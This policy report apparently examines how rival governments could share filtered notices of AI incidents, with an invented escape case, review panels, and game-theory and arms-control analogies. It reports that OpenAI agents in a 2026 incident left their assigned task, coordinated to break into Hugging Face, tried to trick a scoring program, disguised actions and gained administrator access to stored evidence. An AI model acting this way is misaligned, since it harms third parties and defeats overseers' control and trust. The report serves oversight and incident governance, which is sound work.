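A government may have proof that another country is breaking the rules but be unable to publish it without revealing how it got the proof. In the 1990s Germany released drone photographs from the wars in the former Yugoslavia. This alerted Serbian leaders, who were able to return to mass graves and scatter the evidence.

Carnegie and Carson (2020) describe a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. A state may want to expose a rival or clear its own name, but other actors could use the information to adapt in ways that harm it. Leaving out the sensitive details reduces that danger but makes the claim harder to believe, because states have reasons to lie. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can help if it can keep secrets. The state gives its full evidence only to the body, whose experts check it against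 other sources and publish only their conclusions. To keep the evidence secret, the body needs secure storage, strict limits on who sees what, and penalties for leaks.

Carnegie and Carson cite the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, to which the United States had been reluctant to give classified evidence. After the tribunal adopted procedures such as closed hearings, American officials shared important intelligence, which helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. They also found that almost half of the international organisations they surveyed had some process for handling confidential information.

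The statistical evidence in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) comes from the IAEA. It combines data on intelligence that states gave to the agency with an examination of every known case of nuclear proliferation. When the agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Countries may have just hidden their facilities better, but then the extra intelligence might have been expected to raise more suspicions. A bigger problem is that the Additional Protocol, which requires strict protection of confidential information, also gives inspectors access to more places, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from secrecy alone.

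In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) says that sharing intelligence with inspectors is critical to verifying arms control, because intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity and inspectors have the legitimacy to visit and investigate. He also warns that sharing creates risks for both the agencies and the inspectors.

One risk is that a rival's spies penetrate the body. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, expects some intelligence officials to worry about their sources if they share more with the IAEA. Carnegie and Carson reply that protection in bodies like the IAEA is often surprisingly good. How well a document is protected may depend on how many people receive it. In early 2015, an IAEA report on Iran reached the press about two weeks before its official release, according to McIntosh and Burr. That report had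 gone to many governments, any of which could have leaked it, whereas a secretariat can restrict raw intelligence to a few of its own staff.

The body may also become partisan, or appear to. Carnegie and Carson accept that states can give or withhold intelligence to influence whom the body investigates. Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, both formerly of the IAEA, complain that the agency has no transparent process for supplying intelligence or confirming that it is authentic, as quoted in LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*. Hibbs wrote in *Intel Inside* (2012) that specialists had been quietly changing the agency's inspection system for a decade without explaining the changes to its members. Russia has objected that the new system relies too heavily on intelligence and could serve American interests. An accused country can't see the evidence, so it has to trust the secretariat's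 judgement about its accuser.

The argument also applies only partly to AI incidents. Most of Carnegie and Carson's evidence concerns states that informed on others, and they note that a state has less reason to disclose evidence against itself. In the invented case, the releasing state would be reporting its own laboratory. If an international AI body had secure procedures, the receiving state might willingly give it evidence of the foreign intrusion. The releasing state would have a reason to use the body mainly after its rival had noticed something, when the full logs might show that the releasing state had not launched an attack.

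### Who should do the filtering?

The developer knows the record best. Its engineers can tell which details would help someone repeat the attack, and they can start work immediately. But they would also be editing an account of their own failure, while the company worries about lawsuits, customers and competitors. In the invented case, leaving out the details of the monitoring would keep thieves from learning them but would also protect the company's reputation, and an outsider couldn't tell which was the reason for the omission.

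A government cares less about one company's embarrassment and more about military secrets and diplomacy. It may withhold too much for fear of helping a rival, or time a notice to suit a negotiation. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that governments trying to enforce international rules publicise violations selectively, because publicity can make cheating look common and more threatening. A government might likewise withhold its tenth AI accident notice of the year because ten would make its laboratories look reckless.

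An international secretariat has no laboratory to protect, but it depends on its members for money and access. People with experience of the IAEA told McIntosh and Burr that its secretariat tends to be cautious, that it fears outsiders will misunderstand technical material, and that countries can ask it to keep information about them confidential. It is therefore biased towards saying little that would offend a member. A secretariat also can filter only the information it receives, and no AI body today has the right to demand a laboratory's logs.

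In the United States, a nuclear company can already ask the national regulator, the NRC, not to send a sensitive document to the IAEA. The NRC decides, and if it agrees, it chooses a place where IAEA inspectors can read the document instead.

Something similar would suit urgent AI notices. The laboratory would fill in a fixed form, because only its staff would know the facts well enough on the first day. The government would check the form against the record and send it. This would not remove the government's own bias, but the government would have little to edit if both states had already agreed on the fields, the ranges and the threshold for reporting. If rivals ever agreed to create a secretariat, it would be more useful for the longer reports that follow.

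### A one-page notice

The releasing state in the invented case might send the following notice on 9 March, three days after the laboratory shut the agents down.

| Field | What the notice contains | Treatment and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number, date, contact | Notice 1, 9 March; a duty officer who answers at any hour | Keep: the recipient needs someone to call, and can tell if a notice goes missing |
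| Type of event | AI agents under test left a closed network and entered outside computers | Keep, in general terms: otherwise an accident may look like an attack |
| Authorisation | Neither the government nor the developer ordered the intrusion | Keep: this is the claim that matters most in a crisis |
| Period to search | 24 February to 9 March | Coarsen: exact times would show how long the monitoring failed |
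| Organisations at risk in the receiving state | The names of the hospital group and the ministry; no sign of entry so far | Keep these names, but drop the hosting company's customers in other countries |
| Extent of the laboratory's search | Between a quarter and a half of the relevant logs | Coarsen: the recipient can judge what "no sign" is worth without learning what the laboratory records |
| Software and patch | The name of the server software and the version that fixes it | Delay until the patch is ready, and enter "to follow" before then |
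| Traces | The agents' internet addresses, and digital fingerprints of files they left behind | Keep: defenders can't search without them |
| Number of agents | More than 100 | Coarsen: defenders need the scale, but the exact number hints at the laboratory's computing power |
| Current status | The laboratory has stopped the agents and knows of no copies running elsewhere | Keep: defenders need to know whether the danger continues |
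| Developer | A company in the releasing state | Coarsen: the name would direct spies to a laboratory with weak monitoring, at least until the company goes public |
| Exploit code, model details, prompts, agents' reasoning, monitoring methods | No field on the form | Drop: these mainly help someone build a similar model, repeat the attack or steal the weights |
| Permitted use | Defending networks; the recipient may pass the notice to the organisations at risk | Keep: the hospital group has to see the warning to act on it |
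| Updates and questions | Next update on 12 March; answers within 24 hours if an intrusion is under way, otherwise within seven days | Keep: the recipient knows when to expect more and which questions are open |

The search period was the hardest field to design, because exact dates would reveal the three-day delay. The form therefore always gives the fourteen days up to the date of the notice, or a longer period if the intrusion began earlier. This means defenders have to search more than four times as many days of logs, but computers can look for known addresses and fingerprints fairly quickly. If the agents got into the ministry, it will be able to see when from its own logs, and the wider dates will have hidden very little.

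Leaving out the developer's name may also achieve little. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI named itself within days, and a rival with good intelligence might identify the company sooner. The releasing state could reasonably add the name if it thought omitting it would look like a cover-up.

The receiving state can test the addresses and the patch on its own machines, but it can't use the notice to check who gave the agents their orders or whether the laboratory searched a quarter of its logs for intruders. Adding more detail to the authorisation and search fields would expose the laboratory's records without necessarily making these claims more believable.

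The form also covers only dangers that come through ordinary software. It has no field for a danger that arises in training, such as a model learning to hide its abilities, because it deliberately leaves out training methods. The governments could add a field for "other dangers", but officials would then have to describe a secret method in their own words during an emergency. It would be safer to agree beforehand on a separate form for dangers that arise in training, with a longer deadline and reviewers who understand the research.

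## What does a review panel add, and what follows from making it optional?

In the invented case, a review panel could check two claims that the receiving state can't: that nobody ordered the intrusion, and that the laboratory has searched as much of its logs as reported. The value of the panel's findings depends on who its members are, what they may see and publish, and whether the laboratory could have refused the review. The option to refuse matters because the laboratories with the most to hide have the most reason to use it.

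### Choosing and instructing a panel

A laboratory could appoint the panel from its own staff. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up review boards of their safety and security staff to consider catastrophic risks before the company publishes research or shares a model. These people know the systems, and because they already have access, the board adds little risk of a leak. But a rival learns almost nothing from their agreement with the laboratory, because they work for it. A government-appointed panel has a similar problem, because the rival doubts the government too.

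For a rival to take the panel seriously, both governments probably need some say in its membership. They could draw up a list of experts from third countries and let each side strike off names until five remain. This could take months, so they would have to do it before an incident.

Including the receiving state's own nationals on the panel would make the findings more credible to that state, but those nationals would remember whatever they read. One of them might instead help write the panel's questions and choose at random which log files the panel opens, without reading any. The receiving state would then know that its rival hadn't picked the evidence.

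To find out whether anyone ordered the attack, the panel needs access to the agents' instructions, their written reasoning and the staff who launched them, but not to the model's weights. To judge whether the same thing could happen again, it probably needs training records too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a research group that tests AI models for deception, has an interest in getting such access.

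The safest way to limit what a panel discloses is to have it answer a short list of agreed questions with "yes", "no" or "could not determine". Without the last option, a panel that didn't get the relevant records would have to either vouch for something it hadn't checked or make what sounds like an accusation. The panel should also be free to say which records it asked for and didn't receive.

Governments must also decide whether anyone has to act on the panel's conclusions, which is separate from deciding whether work has to be submitted for review. If submitting work for review is optional, outsiders may never hear about the worst cases, and a known problem may go unrepaired if nobody has to act on the conclusions.

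### The bird flu papers

A well-known case in which compliance was optional began in autumn 2011, when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on the bird flu virus H5N1. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both papers described mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

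Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board wanted the world to learn that it could, but feared the details would help someone make such a virus. In December it recommended publishing both papers without those details. Selected scientists would still have received the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

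This advice was not binding. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with it, and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

The plan to give the selected scientists the details never worked, because no system existed for sharing them securely. At the end of March 2012 the board was still calling for such a system, and it noted that many of the difficulties were legal.

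In February the World Health Organization had brought experts together to discuss the studies. The authors presented unpublished data there, clarified their findings and revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, in closed session. Its members read the revised papers, questioned the authors and considered classified security information and unpublished data on the virus in the wild. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

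The majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations didn't seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought Fouchier's paper described viruses that were both. All 18 voting members had the same evidence, so access to secret material doesn't guarantee that a panel will agree about what it means. The board helped its readers by publishing the vote and the minority's reasons, since a single agreed statement would have hidden the disagreement.

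They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing the mutations would help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information. The minority thought surveillance was too slow to benefit soon from this knowledge, and that officials might concentrate on these mutations and miss others that arose naturally.

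The NIH accepted the new advice. According to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, the Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work, so American approval alone didn't settle whether it could be published. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The first plan depended on a public version and a restricted one, but there was no way to deliver the restricted one. Redaction would therefore have kept the details from flu researchers as well as terrorists. Two governments that plan to share filtered AI reports could avoid this problem by deciding in advance who may receive the withheld parts, such as the security team at the company that makes the vulnerable software.

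The December advice was still defensible. Wasil and colleagues point out that a state can release a secret later but can't take back a publication, so waiting kept both choices open. The delay set research back a few months. In the invented case, a delay of that length would leave the hospital group running vulnerable software, so the releasing state couldn't wait for a second vote.

### What reviewers saw of the Hugging Face break-in

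In July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including what instructions the agents had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. The reviewers read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

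A rival government would probably have cared most about what the agents had been instructed to do. METR reported that the agents had been assigned practice targets to attack through one specified flaw, and that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their task. About 1,200 agents had found a way to message each other, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how a program would score their work, so that they could trick it. A similar finding would support the invented notice's claim that nobody ordered the intrusion.

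At first the reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they said in a draft that this selection limited their conclusions, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. The reviewers then took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. If they had left after the two days in OpenAI's original invitation, they would have missed most of this material.

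The three reviewers couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had locked it away, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the reviewers gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that its AI analysts had lied but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

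The agents may also have tampered with the evidence. Over 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, though METR found only small, obvious experiments. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the messages, and OpenAI copied the messages the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed them much, but couldn't rule it out.

The agreement left out some important subjects, so the reviewers didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems, or whether the company's planned repairs would help. They could explain what had happened in July much better than they could judge whether it would happen again.

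OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained. METR stated at the top that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had cut nothing important to the report's conclusions. This gave readers a judgement of the missing material from people who had seen it.

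METR needed an invitation to investigate. It acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from admitting investigators in future, and said this had influenced some decisions during drafting and editing. It stood by its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators.

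Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside review as a substitute for publishing everything relevant to safety. The company says it can't publish all of it because some would help malicious actors or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, in difficult negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

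The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two at OpenAI. It draws on CNA, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| Review | What reviewers can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring, by METR and Redwood, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, on OpenAI's devices and with an escort | A broad summary of a 61-page report, without revealing where OpenAI had made cuts |
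| Anthropic's risks and practices, by METR, announced in October | Internal systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Their own findings. Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined cuts, which METR can publicly criticise |
| Whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, by Apollo, announced in November | Selected models, training records and approved employees, for four months | Two reports. OpenAI can cut confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

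Anthropic's terms for METR come closest to the September promise, but no other evaluator has them yet. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme drew more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that evaluators couldn't read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face reviewers before the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied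 that no standards for such reviews exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes it and considers the evaluators credible. That assessment seems fair. A panel in the invented case could copy one protection from Apollo's terms. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

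Choosing the reviewers gives a company further influence. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic also decides whether to expand an evaluator's access, so even an evaluator without such ties has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

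### Who would volunteer?

Suppose AI projects have hazard scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each project knows its score, and a panel would report it accurately. Outsiders assume that a project that refuses review has the average score of those that refuse. A project is one point worse off for each point of hazard outsiders believe it has, for example because it loses customers or a rival state responds with hostility.

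If review is free, almost every project submits, through a process economists call unravelling. At first, outsiders would assume a score of 50 for any project that didn't submit, so every project below 50 would gain by submitting. The average among the rest would then be 75, so projects between 50 and 75 would submit as well. That would raise the average to 87.5, and so on until only a project with a score of 100 had nothing to gain.

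Now suppose that every project that submits to review loses 10 points because secrets leak. Projects above 80 stay out, and outsiders assume they have the average score of that group, 90. A project at 79 submits, because it would lose 89 points by submitting and 90 by staying out. A project at 81 stays out, because it would lose 91 by submitting. If the loss from leaks is 25 points, every project above 50 stays out. In general, the cutoff is 100 minus twice the loss from leaks.

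| Cost of leaked secrets | Who stays out | Average hazard of those who stay out | Share of all hazard that the panel misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost nobody | Close to 100 | Almost none |
| 10 | Projects above 80 | 90 | 36% |
| 25 | Projects above 50 | 75 | 75% |
| 50 | Everyone | 50 | 100% |

Counting the absent projects understates the problem in the last column, because they are the most dangerous ones. At a cost of 25, the panel sees half the projects but only a quarter of the hazard. Reducing the cost to 10 would bring in the projects between 50 and 80. This is a strong reason to limit what reviewers can take away, even if the limits slow their work.

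The argument depends on outsiders knowing that a project could have entered review and roughly what it would have cost, which they often won't. Suppose review is free but a quarter of projects can't enter for reasons unrelated to their hazard, perhaps because a secrecy law forbids it or no suitable reviewer is available. If outsiders can't tell which projects these are, projects that could enter but score above about 67 can stay silent without being identified. Half of the silent projects then couldn't have entered and have an average score of 50, while the other half chose not to enter and average 83. Outsiders therefore assume a score of about 67 for every silent project, so a project with a worse score gains by staying silent.

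A project's silence is excusable if it couldn't have submitted to the panel and outsiders can confirm this. A government could make such excuses easier to check by listing in advance which secrets justify a refusal and having the panel's chair confirm that one of them applies. A laboratory that doesn't know its own score because it hasn't searched its logs is harder to deal with, because accepting that as a reason not to submit gives it less reason to search.

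A state can plausibly excuse almost any refusal to let a panel review an incident, because its rival knows it would protect its AI secrets even after a harmless accident. The rival therefore can't infer much from a refusal, so there would be little pressure to accept review. A panel that governments could decline would probably see mostly the incidents that worried them least.

### Optional or compulsory review?

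Optional review can start quickly, and a company that has invited reviewers has some reason to help them. In 2026, OpenAI admitted reviewers less than three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in ended, because it didn't have to wait for a law or for agreement on standards. It invited them back twice and gave them more records when they asked.

Compulsory review would bring in projects that refuse voluntary review, but it would also give them more reason to hide things. Staff might write less down, discuss incidents only with lawyers present, or describe a serious escape as several small ones. California is trying a more adversarial approach. In November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over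 documents, but employees who expect one may be less open with the next reviewers.

In the example, suppose compulsory review reaches every project but evasion hides 40% of the hazard, so the panel finds 60%. Under optional review, assuming volunteers hide nothing, the panel finds 64% when the loss from leaks is 10 points but only 25% when it is 25 points. So if reviewers can protect secrets well, optional review does about as much good as compulsory review and is easier to start. Otherwise, compulsory review is better even with a lot of evasion.

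Governments could also discourage refusal without banning it. If hospitals bought AI services only from reviewed laboratories, and the others lost 15 points as a result, a loss of 25 points from leaks would have the same effect on entry as a loss of 10 would otherwise. Public promises might also discourage refusal a little, because a company that has signed the White House accord can't easily claim that it never considered outside review.

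Another possibility is to keep routine reviews optional but require an investigation after a serious incident. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* proposed legislation requiring this for incidents above a set level of severity, and giving investigators the access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months, but thinks narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. In the invented case, a panel might spend its first few days finding out whether anyone ordered the attack, and investigate later how training caused it.

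No law can compel a rival state to admit a panel, but two governments could agree to admit one after any incident above a threshold. If they agreed before either knew what its next accident would look like, neither could submit only its harmless cases for review. Each would accept the risk to its own secrets in return for the other's promise to do the same. A government could still withdraw, as Russia did from New START's inspections, but it would have to do so openly.

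Requiring a laboratory to admit a panel wouldn't ensure that it acted on what the panel found. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during their July and August pilot, and OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October. If a receiving state relies on a panel's assurance that agents can't escape the same way again, the panel needs the right to return and test the repair.

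## Why would a rival believe a filtered report?

Most notices would reach the receiving state without a panel's findings, so its officials would have to judge for themselves. In the invented case, the releasing state reports that nobody ordered the intrusion, but the notice has no field for the agents' instructions or written reasoning. If the agents broke out by themselves, the releasing state would withhold those records because they would help a rival. It would issue an identical notice if its own hackers had sent the agents after the ministry, withholding the records because they would prove its involvement.

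Suppose that before reading the notice, the receiving state's officials think there is an 80% chance that the break-in was an accident. They expect a government to withhold the agents' reasoning 95% of the time after a real accident, and always after an attack. Seeing that the reasoning is missing therefore lowers their estimate only to 79%. An honest government loses almost no credibility by withholding it, but the officials are left without the evidence most likely to show whether the break-in was an accident.

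### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it is as easy to make if false as if true, nobody can check it, and the speaker has an interest in being believed. Such statements can still be informative if the two sides want some of the same things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender who wants exactly the same outcome as the receiver can reveal everything and be believed, but the receiver learns nothing if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Rivals dealing with an AI accident are somewhere between these extremes, since neither wants a crisis but the state releasing the report would like a milder reaction than the facts justify.

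*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes cases where the sender's and receiver's interests partly align. The sender divides the possible truths into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the truth is in. As their interests diverge, fewer and vaguer messages remain believable.

Suppose incidents have a severity from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The receiving state wants its response to match the severity, where 0 means ignoring the incident and 100 means treating it as an attack. The releasing state knows the severity and always wants a response 10 points below it. The releasing state can't credibly report exact figures. After an incident of severity 80, it would report 70 to get the response it wants. The receiving state would learn to add 10 to every figure, so the releasing state would start reporting 60, and soon the receiving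 state could learn nothing from the figures.

A report limited to two messages can be credible. Suppose "minor" means a severity below 70 and "serious" means a severity above 70. The receiving state responds to each message with the average severity in that range, which is 35 for "minor" and 85 for "serious". At severity 80, the releasing state wants a response of 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it truthfully says "serious". At severity 60, it wants a response of 50, which is closer to 35, so it truthfully says "minor".

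The line has to be in the right place. If diplomats put it at 50 because that looks fair, the responses become 25 and 75. The releasing state would then call an incident of severity 55 "minor", because it wants a response of 45, which is closer to 25 than to 75. It would misreport every incident between 50 and 60 in the same way.

Lecture slides from Columbia University show that the number of different messages that can work is also limited. In the slides' example, this limit falls quickly as the two states' preferences move apart.

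| How much milder a response the releasing state wants | Most messages the receiving state can believe |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 2 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, which tells it nothing |

The receiving state learns more from "serious", the message its rival would rather not send, because it covers only 30 points of the scale while "minor" covers 70. Officials use ranges in a notice to protect secrets, but the example gives a second reason to use them, which is that a rival might not believe exact figures.

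The example assumes that a sender can lie without consequences. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this assumption with models in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie, as in the earlier example of projects deciding whether to enter review. Governments are usually somewhere between the two, because they can lie but the lie may be discovered and harm them.

### What makes a statement more credible

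People tend to believe an admission that hurts the person making it. If a government reports a break-in by agents from its country before anyone has noticed, it accepts embarrassment it could have avoided, so the receiving state has good reason to believe its account of where the agents came from. But the admission is much weaker evidence that the break-in was an accident, because a government that had ordered an attack and feared discovery would rather confess to carelessness.

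Admitting that the laboratory's monitoring failed for three days would be more useful, since spies running an operation would probably have watched their agents more closely. To protect the laboratory, the invented notice omits this failure. The releasing state might do better to disclose the failure once engineers have rebuilt the monitoring.

An admission also loses its value if the speaker could gain from it. If Chinese officials admit that their AI companies are behind, American officials who remember earlier negotiations may treat the admission as a bargaining position. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in those negotiations in which Beijing said it was behind and won larger concessions as a result.

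Acts that require a sacrifice can be more convincing than statements. In the invented case, the releasing state could tell the maker of the server software about the flaw. Intelligence agencies value unknown flaws because they can use them for spying, and a government planning another attack would lose the use of this one. An honest government would lose less, although an agency with ten similar flaws could easily spare one.

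Repeated dealings give a government a reason to protect its reputation. Suppose the incident channel is worth 2 points a year to the releasing state, which expects it to last ten years. A lie would gain the state 3 points but have a 20% chance of discovery, which would end the channel. The expected loss is 20% of 20 points, or 4, so the state does better by being honest. If it expects the channel to last only two more years, the expected loss is 0.8 points and it does better by lying. Linking the US-China channel to a trade truce that might lapse therefore makes its notices less believable. A good record can also mislead, because a patient government could send twenty honest notices about small incidents and then lie about the first large one.

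Several sources are better than one only if they don't share a weakness. If each of two sources has a 20% chance of wrongly supporting a false claim, and their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is 4%. If both rely on logs that the same laboratory selected, that chance could still be 20%. In the invented case, a government statement and a company statement would count as little more than one source, but the hosting company's own logs would count as a second.

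The receiving state can also compare the notice with its own logs. These might show the agents trying the hosting company's customers one after another, without singling out the ministry. That would make an accident a more likely explanation, though a careful attacker could imitate the pattern by working more slowly.

### What satellites can confirm

A state can check some of its rival's claims using satellites and other national technical means. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's use of them to check compliance. Each could count the other's missile sites instead of relying on the other's own count.

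The nearest equivalent in AI is a large data centre. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and analysts can estimate how much electricity the site uses. If they estimate 150 megawatts, and each AI chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site could run about 100,000 chips. If the other government had declared only 20,000, its rival would know that something was wrong.

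The estimate doesn't show what the chips are doing. They could be training a model to attack networks or answering customers' questions about recipes. If researchers find a way to train models with half the computing, 100,000 chips can do what used to take 200,000, with no change visible from above. Satellites also can't photograph an algorithm or the results of an internal test. Intercepted messages might reveal some of this, but a government that uses them to challenge a report may expose how it got them.

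Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that nuclear weapons are easier to monitor than AI because nuclear technology needs visible facilities and has relatively few uses. Military and civilian AI are mixed together and often work the same way, so telling them apart would mean looking closely at a country's military and economic secrets.

This leaves room for suspicion even when satellites find nothing. The China specialist Matt Sheehan told the Los Angeles Times that Americans find it hard to believe China's stated focus on practical applications and wonder whether it is a "fake out" for a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". China could hardly disprove this by publishing a list of its data centres, because it could leave secret ones off the list.

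### Forty years of biological declarations

Governments have been sending one another unchecked yearly reports since 1987 under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The members agreed to exchange these reports in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit, a small office in Geneva, collects the reports and passes them on.

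Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. There are six forms:

- research centres, laboratories and programmes for defence against biological weapons;
- unusual outbreaks of disease;
- the publication and use of research;
- relevant laws and regulations;
- past offensive and defensive programmes;
- vaccine factories.

A government can use the cover page to tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024, *BWC confidence-building measures*). A government with a secret programme can tick the same box as one with no programme.

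Fewer than half of the members sent a return in any year before 2021. A record 113 did so in 2024, and 108 of the 189 had done so in 2025 by 12 September, the support unit's latest figure. The number that had never sent one fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript of a meeting in Geneva.

Governments may fail to submit a return even when they have nothing to hide. Bhutan told the same series of meetings that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Some officials who prepare the returns have no legal power to get the information from other ministries. Governments also disagree about whether they have to take part.

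Few officials study the returns that do arrive. The support unit polled about 60 participants at a workshop for the officials responsible. Only 7% said they regularly read other countries' returns, and 29% said they never looked at them. Most governments also restrict their returns to other members, so outside researchers can't check them. Comparing a return with published research or the previous year's return might at least reveal contradictions, but if hardly anyone does this, a state risks little by submitting a false one.

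Even a complete return gives a rival only limited assurance. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) notes broad agreement that the returns lack the detail needed to judge whether a country is complying. The head of the support unit told members that the returns were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". Shearer and colleagues, who interviewed 53 experts, conclude that the returns have not meaningfully increased confidence in compliance.

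Such returns can mislead badly, as the Soviet Union's did. It had helped to set up the Convention, then secretly expanded an offensive weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. When the returns began in 1987, Soviet officials left the programme out of theirs. The original forms covered laboratories, outbreaks, publications and scientific contacts but had no direct question about weapons programmes, so the officials could hide theirs without denying it in writing. Members added the form on past programmes in 1991.

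The first public sign of the programme had come long before the returns, in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. In 1988 Soviet health officials visited the United States and presented the meat story in medical detail, and some American scientists found it plausible. The detail made the false account more convincing, which is a reason for AI laboratories to doubt that long technical conversations will expose one.

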